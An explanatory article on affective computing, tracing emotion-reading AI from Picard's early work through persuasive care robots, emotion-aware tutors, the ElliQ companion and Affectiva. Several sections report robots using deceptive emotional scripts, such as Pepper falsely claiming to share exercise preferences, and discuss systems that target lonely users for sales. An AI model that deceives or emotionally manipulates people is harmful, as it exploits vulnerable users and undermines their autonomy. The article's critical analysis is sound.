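# From care robots to persuasion and influence operations: how emotion-reading and empathic AI changes use

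## What affective computing is and how its purpose can change

Affective computing is the study and design of systems that detect, interpret, simulate or respond to human emotion. It draws on computer science, psychology and neuroscience, and its products range from wearable stress monitors to chatbots that comfort people. Researchers built many of the early systems to help the people using them, such as pupils, patients and frustrated office workers. Related techniques now appear in advertising, political persuasion and military influence work. The extent to which these uses grew out of the earlier systems or developed separately varies.

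Rosalind Picard, an engineer at the MIT Media Laboratory, named the field in a 1995 technical report, *Affective Computing*, which defined it as computing that "relates to, arises from, or influences emotions". She cited neurological evidence that patients whose frontal-lobe damage impairs feeling also struggle with decisions that other people make easily, which suggests that emotion is part of reasoning. She argued that computers that deal with people would therefore need some ability to recognise and express emotion. Her book, also titled *Affective Computing* (Picard, 1997), established the field and changed "influences" in the definition to "deliberately influences".

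Also at MIT in the 1990s, Cynthia Breazeal built Kismet, a robot head with movable ears, eyebrows, eyelids, lips and jaw. Its software classified a speaker's tone of voice as approval, prohibition, attention, comfort or neutral, and the head responded with facial expressions and baby-like babble. Breazeal compared her interactions with Kismet to a caretaker's with an infant, but said it had no feelings.

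The stated aims of the MIT work were modest and mostly meant to help people. In *Affective Computing for HCI* (human-computer interaction), Picard listed reducing users' frustration, helping people communicate emotion comfortably, building the infrastructure to handle emotional information, and making tools that develop social and emotional skills. But Picard was already imagining commercial uses in 1995, including a bank that compared how customers felt when they walked in with how customers felt at a competitor's branch, and software that learned a person's taste and searched shopping catalogues overnight.

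### The loop

Picard's recurring example is a computer piano teacher. When a pupil fumbles the same passage for the third time, cameras and other sensors record a tense face and a run of errors, and the software uses these signals to estimate the probability that the pupil is frustrated. It then selects a response, perhaps a slower pace and some encouragement. If the pupil seemed pleased, it would select a harder exercise. The pupil's next attempt supplies new signals, and the cycle repeats. Picard gave this teacher the explicit objective of maximising pleasure and interest while minimising distress.

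No sensor reads the emotion itself. Picard proposed treating it as a hidden state. In her diagram a person is in one of three states (interest, distress or joy), moves between them with certain probabilities, and in each state is likelier to produce some observations than others, such as a particular inflection of the voice. An algorithm then finds the sequence of states that best explains the observations. She also pointed to a richer family of models, partially observable Markov decision processes, which attach a "reward" to taking a given action in a given state. Reduced to a single step, the choice in such a model is

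a* = argmaxₐ Σₛ P(s | o) · R(s, a)

where o stands for the observed signals, s for a possible emotional state, a for an action open to the system, P(s | o) for the probability of the state given the signals, and R(s, a) for the reward of taking that action when the person is in that state. The system takes the action with the highest expected reward. A full decision process also counts the rewards of later steps, which matters wherever trust built today pays off next month.

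Nothing in the formula says whose good R measures. Suppose an app puts the chance that its user is lonely at 70% and the chance that the user is content at 30%, and suppose these invented rewards:

| Action | Recovery as objective (lonely / content) | Expected reward | Sales as objective (lonely / content) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest phoning a friend | 10 / −1 | 6.7 | 0 / 0 | 0 |
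| Show an offer now | −4 / 0 | −2.8 | 6 / 1 | 4.5 |
| Wait | 0 / 0 | 0 | 2 / 2 | 2 |

The app suggests the phone call if its objective is the user's recovery and shows the offer if its objective is sales. The sensors, the estimate and the arithmetic are the same in both cases, and a tutor would need only another column. Few products contain the formula as a line of code. A designer may instead write the rules by hand, in which case the rules contain the objective.

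If the estimated chance of loneliness falls to 5%, both apps wait. The estimate is useful because it changes what the apps do. If making the offer worked better than waiting in every mood, the seller would do just as well without the sensor. So finding emotion recognition in a sales or campaign tool is weak evidence that reading emotion made the tool more persuasive.

In an early classification, Picard grouped systems by whether they could perceive emotion and whether they could express it. She left out whether they could induce emotion because, she reasoned, all media already do. She wrote that the open questions were "how deliberately, directly, and for what purpose".

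### What the signals can reveal

Emotion recognition means inferring a person's emotional state from face, voice, body signals, text or behaviour, though European law defines the term more narrowly. For faces, most software scores the movements of individual muscles with the Facial Action Coding System, which the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. It then maps combinations of movements to emotions, such as raised cheeks and lifted lip corners to happiness. Useful features of the voice include pitch, loudness and speed. Fear, anger and joy all tend to make speech faster, louder and higher, so it may be easier to detect excitement in a voice than to tell which kind it is. Body sensors also pick up arousal more readily than specific emotions. The survey *Emotions in the Loop* (Hegde and Jayalath, 2025) pairs skin conductance with arousal and stress, and breathing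 rate with calmness, stress and excitement.

Physiological signals can do better than that under favourable conditions. In *Affective computing*, Picard (2003) described an experiment in which her group fitted one person with four skin-surface sensors in the same way each day for several weeks. An algorithm using the sensor data told eight emotions apart with 81% accuracy, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Picard warned against concluding that computers can recognise people's emotions 80% of the time. The algorithm only had to choose among eight labels, much as early speech recognisers only had to tell eight spoken digits apart. The experiment also covered only one person, whose readings for a single emotion could vary more from day to day than readings for different emotions did within a day.

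Reading emotion from faces has drawn the hardest criticism. In 2019 the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues reviewed the research on facial expressions. According to Greene's summary in *The Ethics of AI and Emotional Intelligence* (2020), the review questioned the science behind universal expressions and found "insurmountable difficulties" (Greene's phrase) in reliably inferring specific emotions from pictures of faces. A scowl is good evidence of anger only if angry people usually scowl (reliability) and people who are not angry usually don't (specificity). But angry people may keep a straight face, and people may also scowl when they are concentrating.

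Even professional actors vary in how they express the same emotion. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (2021) reports an analysis of photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios across 13 categories of emotion. Only fear, happiness and surprise were expressed with even moderate reliability and specificity, and viewers judged the faces differently depending on the scenario. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* (2020) reports two studies in northern Tanzania that found little evidence that emotion perception is universal.

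*Social perception inferences of computer-generated faces* (2023), however, recounts work going back to Ekman and Friesen in the 1960s, including a comparison across 27 countries, in which people agreed significantly on which of six emotions a face showed. The Hadza findings directly contradict this work, but the findings about actors do not, because people can agree on what a posed face means without making that face when they feel the emotion. Software that watches real viewers depends on the faces people make when they feel something. Straulino, Scarpazza and Sartori (2023), in *What is missing in the study of emotion expression?*, describe the matter as still debated and argue that moving faces and whole bodies, seen in context, convey much that a set of fixed prototypes misses. The objection is therefore strongest for a still picture of a stranger.

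Picard argued in 1995 that a system need not recognise emotion in all people and situations if it can learn one person's patterns in known circumstances, as a speech recogniser can learn one voice. This partial solution helps a tutor or companion app that has months of contact with a user, but does little for a billboard, which has no such history with passers-by.

Text differs from other evidence of emotion because people often write down what they feel. The survey by Hegde and Jayalath covers a broad test of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two of OpenAI's earlier language models, on 13 tasks. Both were very good at detecting sentiment, emotion and toxicity, but did worse where the cues were implicit, as in measuring engagement. In other tests, smaller models trained for one task beat ChatGPT at structured work, such as identifying which opinion refers to which feature of a product. ChatGPT could also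 infer personality traits from people's writing with considerable accuracy, though with bias related to age and gender. This ability matters for persuasion because personality traits last longer than moods.

Both models are several generations old, so their weaknesses are a poor guide to what current ones miss. Researchers were already narrowing the gap on implicit sentiment by having a model identify the subject of a remark, then the opinion about it, and then whether the feeling was positive or negative. Whatever the model's age, such tests usually compare its label with a human annotator's, and both can be wrong about what the writer felt. As Picard observed in 2003, a conversational system can address this by asking the person how they feel, which a camera cannot do.

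### Errors about one person and errors about a crowd

Imagine a distress detector with 80% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 80% of the people who are distressed, and 80% specificity, meaning that it stays silent for 80% of those who are not. Run it on 1,000 people of whom 10% are distressed. It flags 80 of the 100 distressed people. It also flags 180 of the other 900. Of its 260 alarms, 80 are right, which is about 31%. By Bayes' rule:

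0.8 × 0.1 / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.31

An emotion detector that is too inaccurate to diagnose individuals may still be good enough to compare two advertisements. Suppose it flags 80% of distressed people and 20% of everyone else. If 10% of a counsellor's clients are distressed, more than two-thirds of the clients it flags will not be. Used on audiences, the same detector would flag 26% of viewers for an advertisement that distresses 10% of them, and 38% for one that distresses 30%. With 1,000 viewers for each advertisement, chance would almost never reverse that 12-point gap. The detector's mistakes affect both results alike, so they largely cancel in the comparison. Picard proposed this kind of use when she suggested measuring how frustrating an interface is for a whole class of users. Affectiva, a company that grew out of her laboratory, later sold audience measurement to advertisers.

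Averaging removes only errors that are unrelated to what the analyst is comparing. If the software classifies laughter as distress, a funny advertisement will score badly no matter how large the audience is.

Targeting individuals falls somewhere between these cases, because how much a mistake matters depends on the objective. Distressed people are three times as common among the 260 flagged people as in the general population. That may not be good enough for a clinic, but a seller who loses almost nothing by showing an offer to the wrong person might find it useful, and the people wrongly flagged would never know.

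### Persuasion, manipulation and emotional targeting

Persuasion changes what someone believes or does by giving reasons or appeals that the person can inspect and reject. Manipulation works by deception or by exploiting a weakness, without the person's informed judgement. Both can involve emotion, so its presence alone doesn't show which is happening. In Picard's example, an employee whose boss is shouting may properly notice the anger and calm it by sharing new information. The employee's behaviour is harder to judge if they detect the anger covertly and change it for a wicked purpose.

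In *From knowing too little to knowing too much*, the philosopher Lydia Farina distinguishes manipulation from other influence by whether people have access to the influencer's reasons. Farina contrasts a friend who invites you for a morning run, knowing that you want to run more, with Iago, whose lies drive Othello to a jealous rage. Unlike you, Othello cannot see the motive of the person influencing him, and he ends up with emotions he would not otherwise have had. Following Michael Klenk, Farina adds that manipulation needs no intent, since carelessness about how an influence works can be enough. This fits the loop well, because a system tuned on sales figures may come to approach people when they are lonely even if no designer chose that. But access to reasons seems too narrow as a complete test, since a casino can exploit a compulsion even when everyone knows why it wants its customers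 to stay.

Farina argues more broadly that better emotion recognition exchanges one problem for another. Systems with too little information misjudge people, while those with enough to predict and induce emotions can interfere with the deliberation that autonomy depends on, in which people check an action against their own values. Farina grants that someone who wants help controlling a dangerous emotion may welcome such a system, so her conclusion is about what these systems can do, and whether they cause harm depends on how they are used. She also notes that a manipulator benefits from reading emotions before and after the attempt, to confirm that it worked. In commerce, a purchase often confirms this more easily.

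Emotional appeals are different from emotional targeting. A charity that shows every viewer the same film of a hungry child is making an emotional appeal, and it doesn't need to know anything about anyone's mood. If it waited to show the film until a viewer's messages suggested sadness, it would be targeting, which means choosing the message, its timing or its recipient according to an inferred state or disposition. If a moving message beats a dull one, that shows the appeal works, but to show that targeting works, researchers have to compare a message matched to people's moods with the same message sent at random.

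### How a technique travels

When a method from therapy turns up in a campaign office, it is useful to establish whether people, firms, data, software or ideas moved. A researcher may have changed employer, or a company built for one market may have started selling to another, and job histories and contracts record such changes. Recordings collected for one purpose may have been used to train a product with a different purpose, which consent forms, licences and dataset descriptions can help show. The same code or trained model may be running inside a new product. Someone may also have read about an idea and used it, with or without citing the source. One case can involve several of these routes, and they differ in how far anyone can stop them, because a licence can forbid the reuse of data or code but nobody can recall a published idea.

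Resemblance between a caring system and an exploitative one is poor evidence that one came from the other, because people can develop the same techniques independently. Aristotle taught speakers how to arouse an audience's emotions, as Picard pointed out, and marketers and politicians did not need research to learn that emotional appeals work. A firm that tests thousands of messages to see which sell best may settle on ones that play on loneliness without having read any affective computing research.

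### Early warnings

Researchers in the field foresaw some of this. When a student asked Picard in the 1990s whether affective computing was better left unexplored, she replied that the worst result of recognising and inducing emotion might be "emotion manipulation for malicious purposes", and that cinema, marketing and politics already did this. She found the idea of machines acting on their own emotions, like the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, far more sinister. Thirty years later, that ranking looks doubtful. She also proposed, as a safeguard, that computers that read emotions should show people what they are reading. This would have shown people the system's estimate of their emotions, but not what the system was rewarded for doing.

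*Affective Sensors, Privacy, and Ethical Contracts* (Reynolds and Picard, 2004) drew attention to a solicitation from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, for a system to recognise emotional states, both to enhance human performance and to detect criminal intent. The solicitation emphasised technologies that work without people's consent or knowledge. Reynolds and Picard argued that designers build moral decisions into such systems when they choose which emotions to recognise, who sees the results and how to use them, and that users should get those decisions as an explicit contract. In their survey, 64 people imagined music and news services that sensed their emotions. On a scale from 1 (privacy "completely invaded") to 7 ("completely respected"), those who read a contract averaged 3.4 and those who did not averaged 2.6. The contract did not significantly change people's willingness to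 use the system, and those who read it were told that the service had kept its word for a month, which real users cannot assume.

Reynolds (2005) studied the problem experimentally in *Adversarial Uses of Affective Computing and Ethical Implications*, an MIT doctoral thesis that Picard supervised. He observed that most research in the field assumed systems were meant to benefit their users, and he defined adversarial use as use "with the goal of hindering some users". He built three situations in which sensors passed emotional signals to an opponent. In the first, participants did a tedious quiz and could earn more by overstating how many problems they had solved. In the second, job candidates, some of whom hid or distorted information, earned a reward for being hired, and interviewers earned a reward for hiring honest candidates. The third was a simple poker-like game against an adversary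 with extra information about the player's emotions or the state of play.

Reynolds expected that people whose signals reached an adversary would perform worse than people using comparable systems without sensing, and would judge the system's ethics differently. He described the results as complex and said the context of use strongly influenced participants' ethical judgements. The thesis is better evidence that the field foresaw hostile uses than of how much an adversary gains from them. Its design was still ahead of its time because it kept the technology roughly constant and changed whom it served.

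According to Greene, the field's main conference did not hold its first panel on misuse until 2019. The MIT Media Lab's *Statement of Policy for Research Experiments* commits the lab's affective computing researchers to anticipating "harmful or malicious ramifications" of their work. Mohammad (2021) set out fifty ethical considerations for emotion recognition. The harms he named include suppressing dissidents and manipulating voters, which Picard's piano teacher would hardly suggest.

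## Care robots and tutors built to change behaviour

Residents of care homes sometimes refuse a meal or their medication, and a member of staff may then spend 10 to 20 minutes explaining why it matters. Shane Saunderson, then a roboticist at the University of Toronto, described these conversations in Hopkin's *Scientific American* podcast *To Better Persuade a Human, a Robot Should Use This Trick*, and concluded that robots doing such work "do need to know how to be persuasive". He also told U of T Engineering, his faculty's news service, that a robot without that ability would say "Take your pills", the patient might say no, and the home would have to call a nurse anyway.

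Designers of care robots and automated tutors wanted to change behaviour from the start, as physiotherapists and teachers do, so nobody had to divert their work from care to persuasion.

### Jelly beans and bossy robots

Saunderson and his supervisor, Goldie Nejat, began by comparing ways for a robot to persuade people. In *It Would Make Me Happy if You Used My Guess* (Saunderson and Nejat, 2019), 200 people estimated the number of jelly beans in a jar. Two commercial robots, Leia and Luke, suggested different numbers and competed to influence the estimate, using strategies drawn at random from a set of ten. One strategy was a polite request, and another was to tell people they would be idiots to ignore the robot's guess. For the logical strategy, the robot said its computer vision system could detect the number and pointed repeatedly at the jar as if counting. For the emotional strategy,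 it clutched its hands to its chest and said it would be happy if the person used its guess.

Saunderson expected logic to be the most persuasive strategy, but emotion did slightly better. The paper calls the study exploratory and concludes only that these two strategies had more potential than the other eight. With 200 people spread over ten strategies, the sample was too small to support a much stronger conclusion. *Investigating Strategies for Robot Persuasion in Social Human–Robot Interaction* (Saunderson and Nejat, 2022) provides better evidence from a narrower experiment. One robot used either the emotional or the logical strategy while the other behaved neutrally, and the emotional strategy had significantly more influence than both logic and neutral behaviour. Age and gender made no significant difference, but people in business, engineering and the physical sciences moved closer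 to the robots' suggestions than people in the life sciences and humanities.

The robots had no estimate of anyone's mood, so both experiments tested emotional appeals but not emotional targeting. The appeal that worked best was untrue, since no guess could make Leia or Luke happy. Saunderson noticed participants responding with "oohs" and "awws", which he took as a sign of social connection. An adult who finds a robot endearing and plays along is not really deceived, but a care-home resident with dementia might be.

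Saunderson and Nejat then varied the robot's status in *Persuasive robots should avoid authority* (2021). In the study, 32 volunteers did tests of attention and memory, such as listening to a list of directions and working out where on a grid they would end up. After the volunteer's first guess, Pepper, a humanoid robot about four feet tall, suggested an answer, and the volunteer then gave a final one. Some volunteers met Saunderson as the experimenter and Pepper as a helper. Others were alone with Pepper, which welcomed them to its own study. Everyone did the tasks under two payment schemes. In one, Pepper offered money for correct answers, and in the other it deducted money for wrong ones.

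Pepper was more persuasive as a peer than as an authority, and when offering rewards than when threatening penalties. Saunderson and Nejat had expected the authority to be more persuasive, based on research on human persuaders. They suggest that people may not accept a robot as a legitimate authority, or may feel that it threatens their autonomy. Men seemed to object more than women, though dividing 32 people by both role and gender leaves very small groups. According to U of T Engineering's *Humanoid robots that behave with less authority are more persuasive*, the funders included AGE-WELL, a network that develops technology for older adults and their carers. The intended use was therefore care, but the practical advice (acting as a friendly equal and offering rewards) would be just as useful to a salesperson.

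### Exercise, and an appeal that backfired

Socially assistive robots help people through conversation and company instead of physical work, for instance by coaching them through rehabilitation exercises. In *Effective persuasion strategies for socially assistive robots*, Winkle, Lemaignan and colleagues (2019) called such tasks "essentially instances of persuasion" and pointed to earlier interviews in which therapists described persuading patients to do their exercises.

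The researchers used a standard psychological theory, the elaboration likelihood model, which distinguishes people who weigh an argument from people who lack the motivation or ability to do so and respond more to cues about the speaker, such as likeability. Many patients facing a dull exercise probably belong in the second group. The researchers therefore varied what Pepper said about itself and the participant before it asked the participant to do as many wrist turns as they wanted. A hidden operator controlled the robot, which stopped the session at 30 turns.

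| Pepper's opening conversation | Participants | Average wrist turns |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral facts about itself, local transport and the weather | 22 | 15.1 |
| Expertise: physiotherapists had programmed it | 20 | 19.5 |
| Goodwill: it asked how the participant felt and gave a matching reply | 28 | 24.9 |
| Similarity: it claimed the same exercise preferences as the participant | 20 | 25.3 |

Scores were clearly higher with goodwill and similarity than with the neutral conversation, but not significantly higher with expertise. The gap between goodwill and neutral was large, at about 1.2 standard deviations (SD), a measure of spread that allows comparison between effects measured on different scales. The cap at 30 may have hidden part of this gap.

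In the goodwill script, Pepper gave a simple empathic response, telling participants who admitted to disliking exercise that this was understandable and that the exercise was quite easy. The similarity script was a lie, because Pepper claimed to have chosen whatever the participant had just chosen. That is manipulation by the definitions used here, even though its purpose was to get people to exercise.

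Participants' ratings of the robot's credibility and likeability did not differ significantly between the groups and did not correlate with the number of wrist turns. About half of those in the goodwill and similarity groups thought the robot's behaviour was not very genuine or not genuine at all. Winkle and colleagues offer several explanations, including poorly suited questionnaires and influence that people did not notice. Whatever the explanation, a company could not rely on a satisfaction survey to find out whether its robot was influencing people. One participant knew that somebody had programmed the robot to seem genuine but didn't mind, trusting that the programmer wanted people to feel cared about, even though the participant could not see the programmer's objective.

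Emotional appeals can also fail. In *Would you trust a robot with your mental health?*, Alam, Johnston and colleagues (2021) asked 115 people online to write their opinion of robot psychologists, then showed them a one-minute video of the robot Pepper arguing for them. In the emotional version, Pepper told the story of Lisa, a depressed woman who had lost her baby and whom two human counsellors had given up on. In the logical version, it listed four reasons why a robot would do the job well, including that it could not catch a patient's low mood. From the written opinions, the first author judged that about 70% of participants had attitudes based on feeling and that the rest had weighed pros and cons.

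Among people whose opinion improved, those with feeling-based attitudes gained 5.3 points after the story and 2.2 after the list. Among people whose opinion worsened, those with reasoned attitudes dropped 7.1 points after the story and 3.3 after the list, a result Alam and colleagues call backfiring.

This finding rests on 17 people. The comparison splits participants by whether their opinion rose or fell, so it shows how far opinion dropped among those whose opinion fell, not how likely the story was to lower it. The story had an Indian-accented voice and the list a British one, so accent may explain part of the difference. The study does support an overall interaction between type of appeal and type of attitude, which was statistically significant across all 115 participants. Average opinion fell among both men and women, so neither script made Pepper an effective advocate for its own role.

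Alam and colleagues therefore proposed that a robot could classify a person's attitude during conversation and choose an appeal to match. Until it could do so accurately, they wrote, it should use only logical appeals in fields such as mental health. Their paper is about therapy and disaster rescue, but the proposal is close to emotional targeting and could also be applied to selling.

### How much of this carries over to care

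Guessing games leave out most of what makes care difficult. A person estimating a number of jelly beans has no stake in the answer and little knowledge of it, so they lose nothing by adopting a robot's number. A resident who refuses a pill may have a reason, such as nausea or a wish to be left alone, and will face the same request tomorrow. Winkle and colleagues measured behaviour that resembles therapy, but their participants had healthy wrists, only one was 65 or older, and the test was a single laboratory session. A robot that persuades people in one session may have less influence by the second week.

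Familiarity might have the opposite effect. In another Toronto study, Saunderson and Nejat had two robots ask people for favours, and people found the one they already knew more persuasive and trustworthy. They were also more willing to help when the robot asked indirectly. That suggests a robot in someone's home could gain influence over time, though a favour for a robot is again easy to grant. Together, the experiments make it credible that warmth increases compliance with small requests, but they don't show that it would get a reluctant patient to take medication for a year.

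### A tutor that noticed boredom

Teaching also involves keeping reluctant people going. According to The Hechinger Report's *Computer tutors can read students' emotions*, human tutors spend about half their time dealing with how pupils feel about what they are learning. Early tutoring software tracked only right and wrong answers.

Affective AutoTutor was one of the best-known attempts to make a tutor respond to learners' emotions. The original AutoTutor taught physics, computer literacy and scientific reasoning by typed conversation. In *AutoTutor detects and responds to learners affective and cognitive states*, D'Mello, Jackson and colleagues (2008) described a version that also sensed cues to learners' emotions, inferred what they felt and responded. Rosalind Picard and Rana el Kaliouby, who later co-founded Affectiva, were co-authors.

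The tutor used conversational cues, large body movements and facial features to class the learner as bored, confused or frustrated. The 2008 description adds engagement. The tutor's responses came from "fuzzy" production rules, which are if-then rules whose conditions can be partly true. The original rules used how well the learner was doing, and the new version added the learner's emotional state. The designers drew the rules from psychological theory and the advice of expert human tutors.

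In *I Feel Your Pain*, D'Mello, Blanchard and colleagues describe a tutor that told a mildly bored learner that "this stuff can be kind of dull sometimes" and that it would help them get through it. It told a confused learner that some of the material was confusing and that they would understand it if they kept going. The second reply attributes the confusion to the material because learners who blame their own ability tend to give up. An animated character delivered the lines with a suitable facial expression and tone of voice, in the hope that learners would catch its mood.

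*A Time for Emoting* (2010), the team's original report, compared the two versions with 84 learners, each of whom had two 30-minute sessions with one of them. Learners who knew little about the subject learned more from the emotion-sensing tutor in the second session, while those who already knew a lot learned less from it in the first. The sympathy may have distracted the stronger students. Overall, gains rose between sessions with the new tutor and levelled off with the old one.

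The experiment cannot separate the effect of the sensing from that of the encouragement, because the old tutor offered neither.

### Later trials of emotion-aware tutoring

Two other experiments in the review by D'Mello and colleagues isolated the effect of emotion sensing. UNC-ITSpoke, a spoken physics tutor, was built to detect uncertainty in a student's voice and give extra explanation when an answer was right but hesitant. Its designers divided 72 learners among this version, one that gave the same extra explanation at random moments, and one that gave none. Learners using the responsive version did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the tutor missed chances to respond because it made many errors in detecting uncertainty.

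In the other study, Picard and Winslow Burleson built an on-screen companion for children solving a puzzle. It copied the child's expressions and posture after a four-second delay, using a camera and sensors for posture, skin conductance and pressure on the mouse. Some of the 61 children had a companion that instead replayed the movements of average participants. Mirroring the child made no significant overall difference to perseverance, frustration or bonding with the character. Girls who had both mirroring and emotional support reported less frustration, but that result came from an exploratory analysis with seven or eight children in each group. Both this study and the one on uncertainty were too small to rule out a useful effect.

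Some tutors produced emotions deliberately. In a game that taught scientific reasoning, two animated characters contradicted each other, and sometimes the one playing the expert was wrong. Learners who became confused did substantially better on later tests, but the contradictions didn't help the others. In another experiment, researchers played learners a racing heartbeat and told them it was their own, which improved their answers to questions that required inference. Both methods relied on deceiving learners for their own benefit. That is still deception rather than open persuasion, and teachers who use such methods should explain them to pupils afterwards.

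D'Mello and colleagues concluded that almost every benefit depended on the learner or the lesson, and that no single strategy would suit everyone. One of the researchers worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, which also published the volume. The Army was interested in training, so this connection is poor evidence that tutoring systems lead to psychological operations.

In *Evaluating Recent Advances in Affective Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, Fernández-Herrero (2024) reviewed 30 studies of 27 systems and described most such tutors as research projects with no significant impact on current education. The systems' results were mixed. One that chose material according to students' emotions made 85 students more engaged and less bored but did not significantly improve their performance. Another, which adjusted its feedback to learners' anxiety about speaking a foreign language, reduced that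 anxiety and improved learning. In the same study, though, a supportive character helped whether or not it adapted to the learner.

A larger study tested MathSpring, which many American schools already use. According to *An Efficacy Study of the MathSpring Personalized Learning System* by WestEd, a research organisation, the system infers frustration, anxiety and boredom from pupils' performance and behaviour, and animated companions respond with support. WestEd randomly assigned teachers of 10- to 12-year-olds in Massachusetts to use it for a school year or to teach as usual, and 64 teachers took part. IES's *An Efficacy Study of the MathSpring Personalized Learning System* (2019), a project page of the US education department's research arm, now reports no significant difference in mathematics scores or in how pupils felt about mathematics, and no subgroup that benefited more than others.

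Pupils in the classes that used MathSpring most did better than the comparison group. But teachers decided how much to use it, and the teachers who used it a lot may have differed in other ways. Half of the pupils spent 150 minutes or less on it all year, so the trial is a fair test of the effect of adopting the software but a weaker test of the effect of heavy use.

Language models have made warm conversation easy to produce, and the pattern has so far held. In a user study of *MathBuddy* (2025), a tutor that infers emotion from text and faces, users were generally more satisfied when emotion sensing was on. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) found no link between a tutor's encouragement after a confused message and the student's understanding in the next one. That interval is very short, and any effect of encouragement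 on persistence could take weeks to appear.

Rief, Hladký and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational AI Meets Mindfulness*, gave some pupils at an international school in Japan an algebra tutor with a fox character, Matt, who chatted about feelings and offered breathing exercises. Others had the same tutor without these features. Because of illness and a subway incident, only 42 of the 252 pupils had complete data. Neither learning nor anxiety differed significantly between the groups. Pupils with the supportive Matt agreed more strongly that he was very concerned about their well-being, although overall ratings of his warmth did not differ. In the log data, which covered all 252 pupils, those with the supportive Matt completed fewer steps of algebra, about 12 against 21. The chats ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. A current model might teach better, but it would probably also be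 better at making children believe that it cares.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial of Google's LearnLM in UK classrooms. Human tutors supervised the model's messages and used what they knew about the students to add social and emotional nuance. Students taught this way were 5.5 percentage points more likely to succeed on a new topic than those with human tutors alone, with an uncertainty range from 1.4 points less likely to 12.4 points more likely. The result is encouraging for AI tutoring, but it is not evidence for automated emotion recognition, because humans handled that part. European Union law now largely forbids emotion recognition in schools when it relies on biometric data such as faces or voices.

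Across these studies, emotional support changed how pupils felt about a tutor more reliably than it changed what they learned. That result is disappointing for a school, but a company that aims to keep customers attached would consider it a success.

### ElliQ

ElliQ is the closest thing on the market to the companion Saunderson had in mind. Intuition Robotics, an Israeli company, makes it for older people who live alone. It looks like a desk lamp with a touch screen beside it. It uses language models to hold conversations, which it often starts itself. It keeps track of medication, suggests phoning a relative, leads cognitive exercises and encourages people to attend check-ups. According to *Negotiating independence* (Oitzman and Demaitre, 2026) in *The Robot Report*, it also watches for changes in sleep, mood and daily activity and can alert family members or clinicians. Dor Skuler, the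 chief executive, compares it to a "digital granddaughter".

The company's code of ethics, printed in full in *Building a companion* (Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues, 2026), is unusually frank about persuasion. A principle added in 2026 refers to the AI's power to "promote and drive human behavior change" and commits the company to using that power for the user's well-being. The code acknowledges that users often trust and follow recommendations they never asked for.

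The code forbids ElliQ to pass as human or deceive users about what it is. The designers gave it no face, and it reminds people that it is a robot if they seem confused. The code would rule out some of the Toronto and Bristol scripts, such as Pepper's claim to have exercise preferences. It doesn't solve the harder problem that a person can know ElliQ is a machine and still feel that it cares. Oitzman and Demaitre report that users see it as "something between a therapist and a spouse".

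On dependence, the code says that AI should strengthen human relationships, not replace them. It also says that ElliQ creates opportunities for contact with other people and limits how often it approaches the user each day. Skuler, contrasting ElliQ with health providers who are proud to contact patients once a month, said "We do it 45 times a day." Some of those contacts may be conversations the user began, and someone who lives alone may welcome all 45. But because the code gives no number for the daily limit, nobody outside the company can check whether ElliQ keeps to it.

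The evidence for ElliQ's effects comes mostly from its maker, Intuition Robotics. In a company survey, 93% of users said that it reduced their loneliness and 96% that it improved their health and wellness. The company also reports that more than 90% of users stayed with its wellness coaching through the first month and that 60% met or exceeded their health goals. None of these figures has a comparison group. People who dislike a robot are less likely to keep it and answer surveys about it, and goals that users negotiate may be easy. Berlinger and colleagues write that long-term data on older adults' use of AI tools do not yet exist. Two of the paper's seven authors, including Skuler, work for Intuition Robotics, and the paper analyses the company's promises without testing whether the robot's behaviour matches them.

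### Who sets the goal, who can refuse and who pays

In Saunderson's care home, the resident wants to skip the pill and the staff want the resident to take it. A persuasive robot would serve the staff's goal. That may well be in the resident's interest, but the robot would count as successful if it reduced refusals, including reasonable ones. Pupils have even less say. In the MathSpring trial, teachers agreed to take part, classes were randomly assigned to get the software, and the children whose moods the software estimated did not pay the additional cost of $48 per pupil.

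ElliQ and its user negotiate wellness goals, and if a relative suggests one, the user must agree before ElliQ promotes it. Skuler says the same holds for clinicians' recommendations. Berlinger and colleagues describe an exception. Once a user connects ElliQ to health professionals, the professionals set some goals themselves, including medication instructions and appointment reminders. The user then consents to the connection, possibly months before a particular instruction arrives. Under the code, the user's wishes should govern the robot's unprompted suggestions "when possible".

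Refusing a robot's suggestions also gets harder as the relationship deepens. It is easy to turn down an unfamiliar robot in a laboratory, but someone who talks to ElliQ all day and has few other people to talk to may accept its suggestions just to avoid friction. Intuition Robotics, which makes ElliQ, treats trust as a central measure of success, and the suggestions work because users trust the robot.

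The company has sold ElliQ directly to older people and their families since 2022. State agencies in New York and Washington have run pilots, and in 2026 Washington began to pay for it through Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. These payers have their own interests. ElliQ can use a chat about a trip to the market to score how well someone manages everyday tasks, and the company says that Medicaid or long-term care providers can receive the score. The score could bring a struggling person more help, or be used to argue that they should no longer live alone. The code requires the user's explicit permission before sharing data, but this protects people only if they understand during the chat that they are also being assessed.

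While developing ElliQ, Intuition Robotics asked whether a relative who had paid for the robot should have a claim on its data, a problem Skuler calls "the AI's loyalty". The company decided in the user's favour. It also promised never to exploit the relationship to sell more products, and ElliQ cannot access a user's financial data even if the user asks. Both commitments go further than the law requires in most of the United States. But the company wrote them and updates them periodically, and it chose a shared code over an internal "ethics police" that would approve every feature. If Intuition Robotics later decided to use the relationship for sales, or was bought by a firm with other plans, ElliQ would already hold data on when each user was lonely.

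## Affectiva: from autism support to advertising and election debates

Affectiva's founders were building aids for autistic people at the MIT Media Lab before they started the company in 2009. Advertisers soon became its main customers, and Smart Eye, a Swedish maker of driver-monitoring systems, bought it in 2021. Affectiva's move from research to business is the best documented in affective computing, because the founders gave many interviews and published their methods.

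### From autism aid to advertising business

Rana el Kaliouby began writing software to read faces as a doctoral student at Cambridge in the early 2000s. According to MIT News, she had only about 100 expressions to train it on, and they were so stereotyped that the software would miss a mildly surprised face. People also found the task hard. When 18 people watched videos of faces and sorted them into six kinds of mental state, such as agreement or confusion, they were right 54% of the time.

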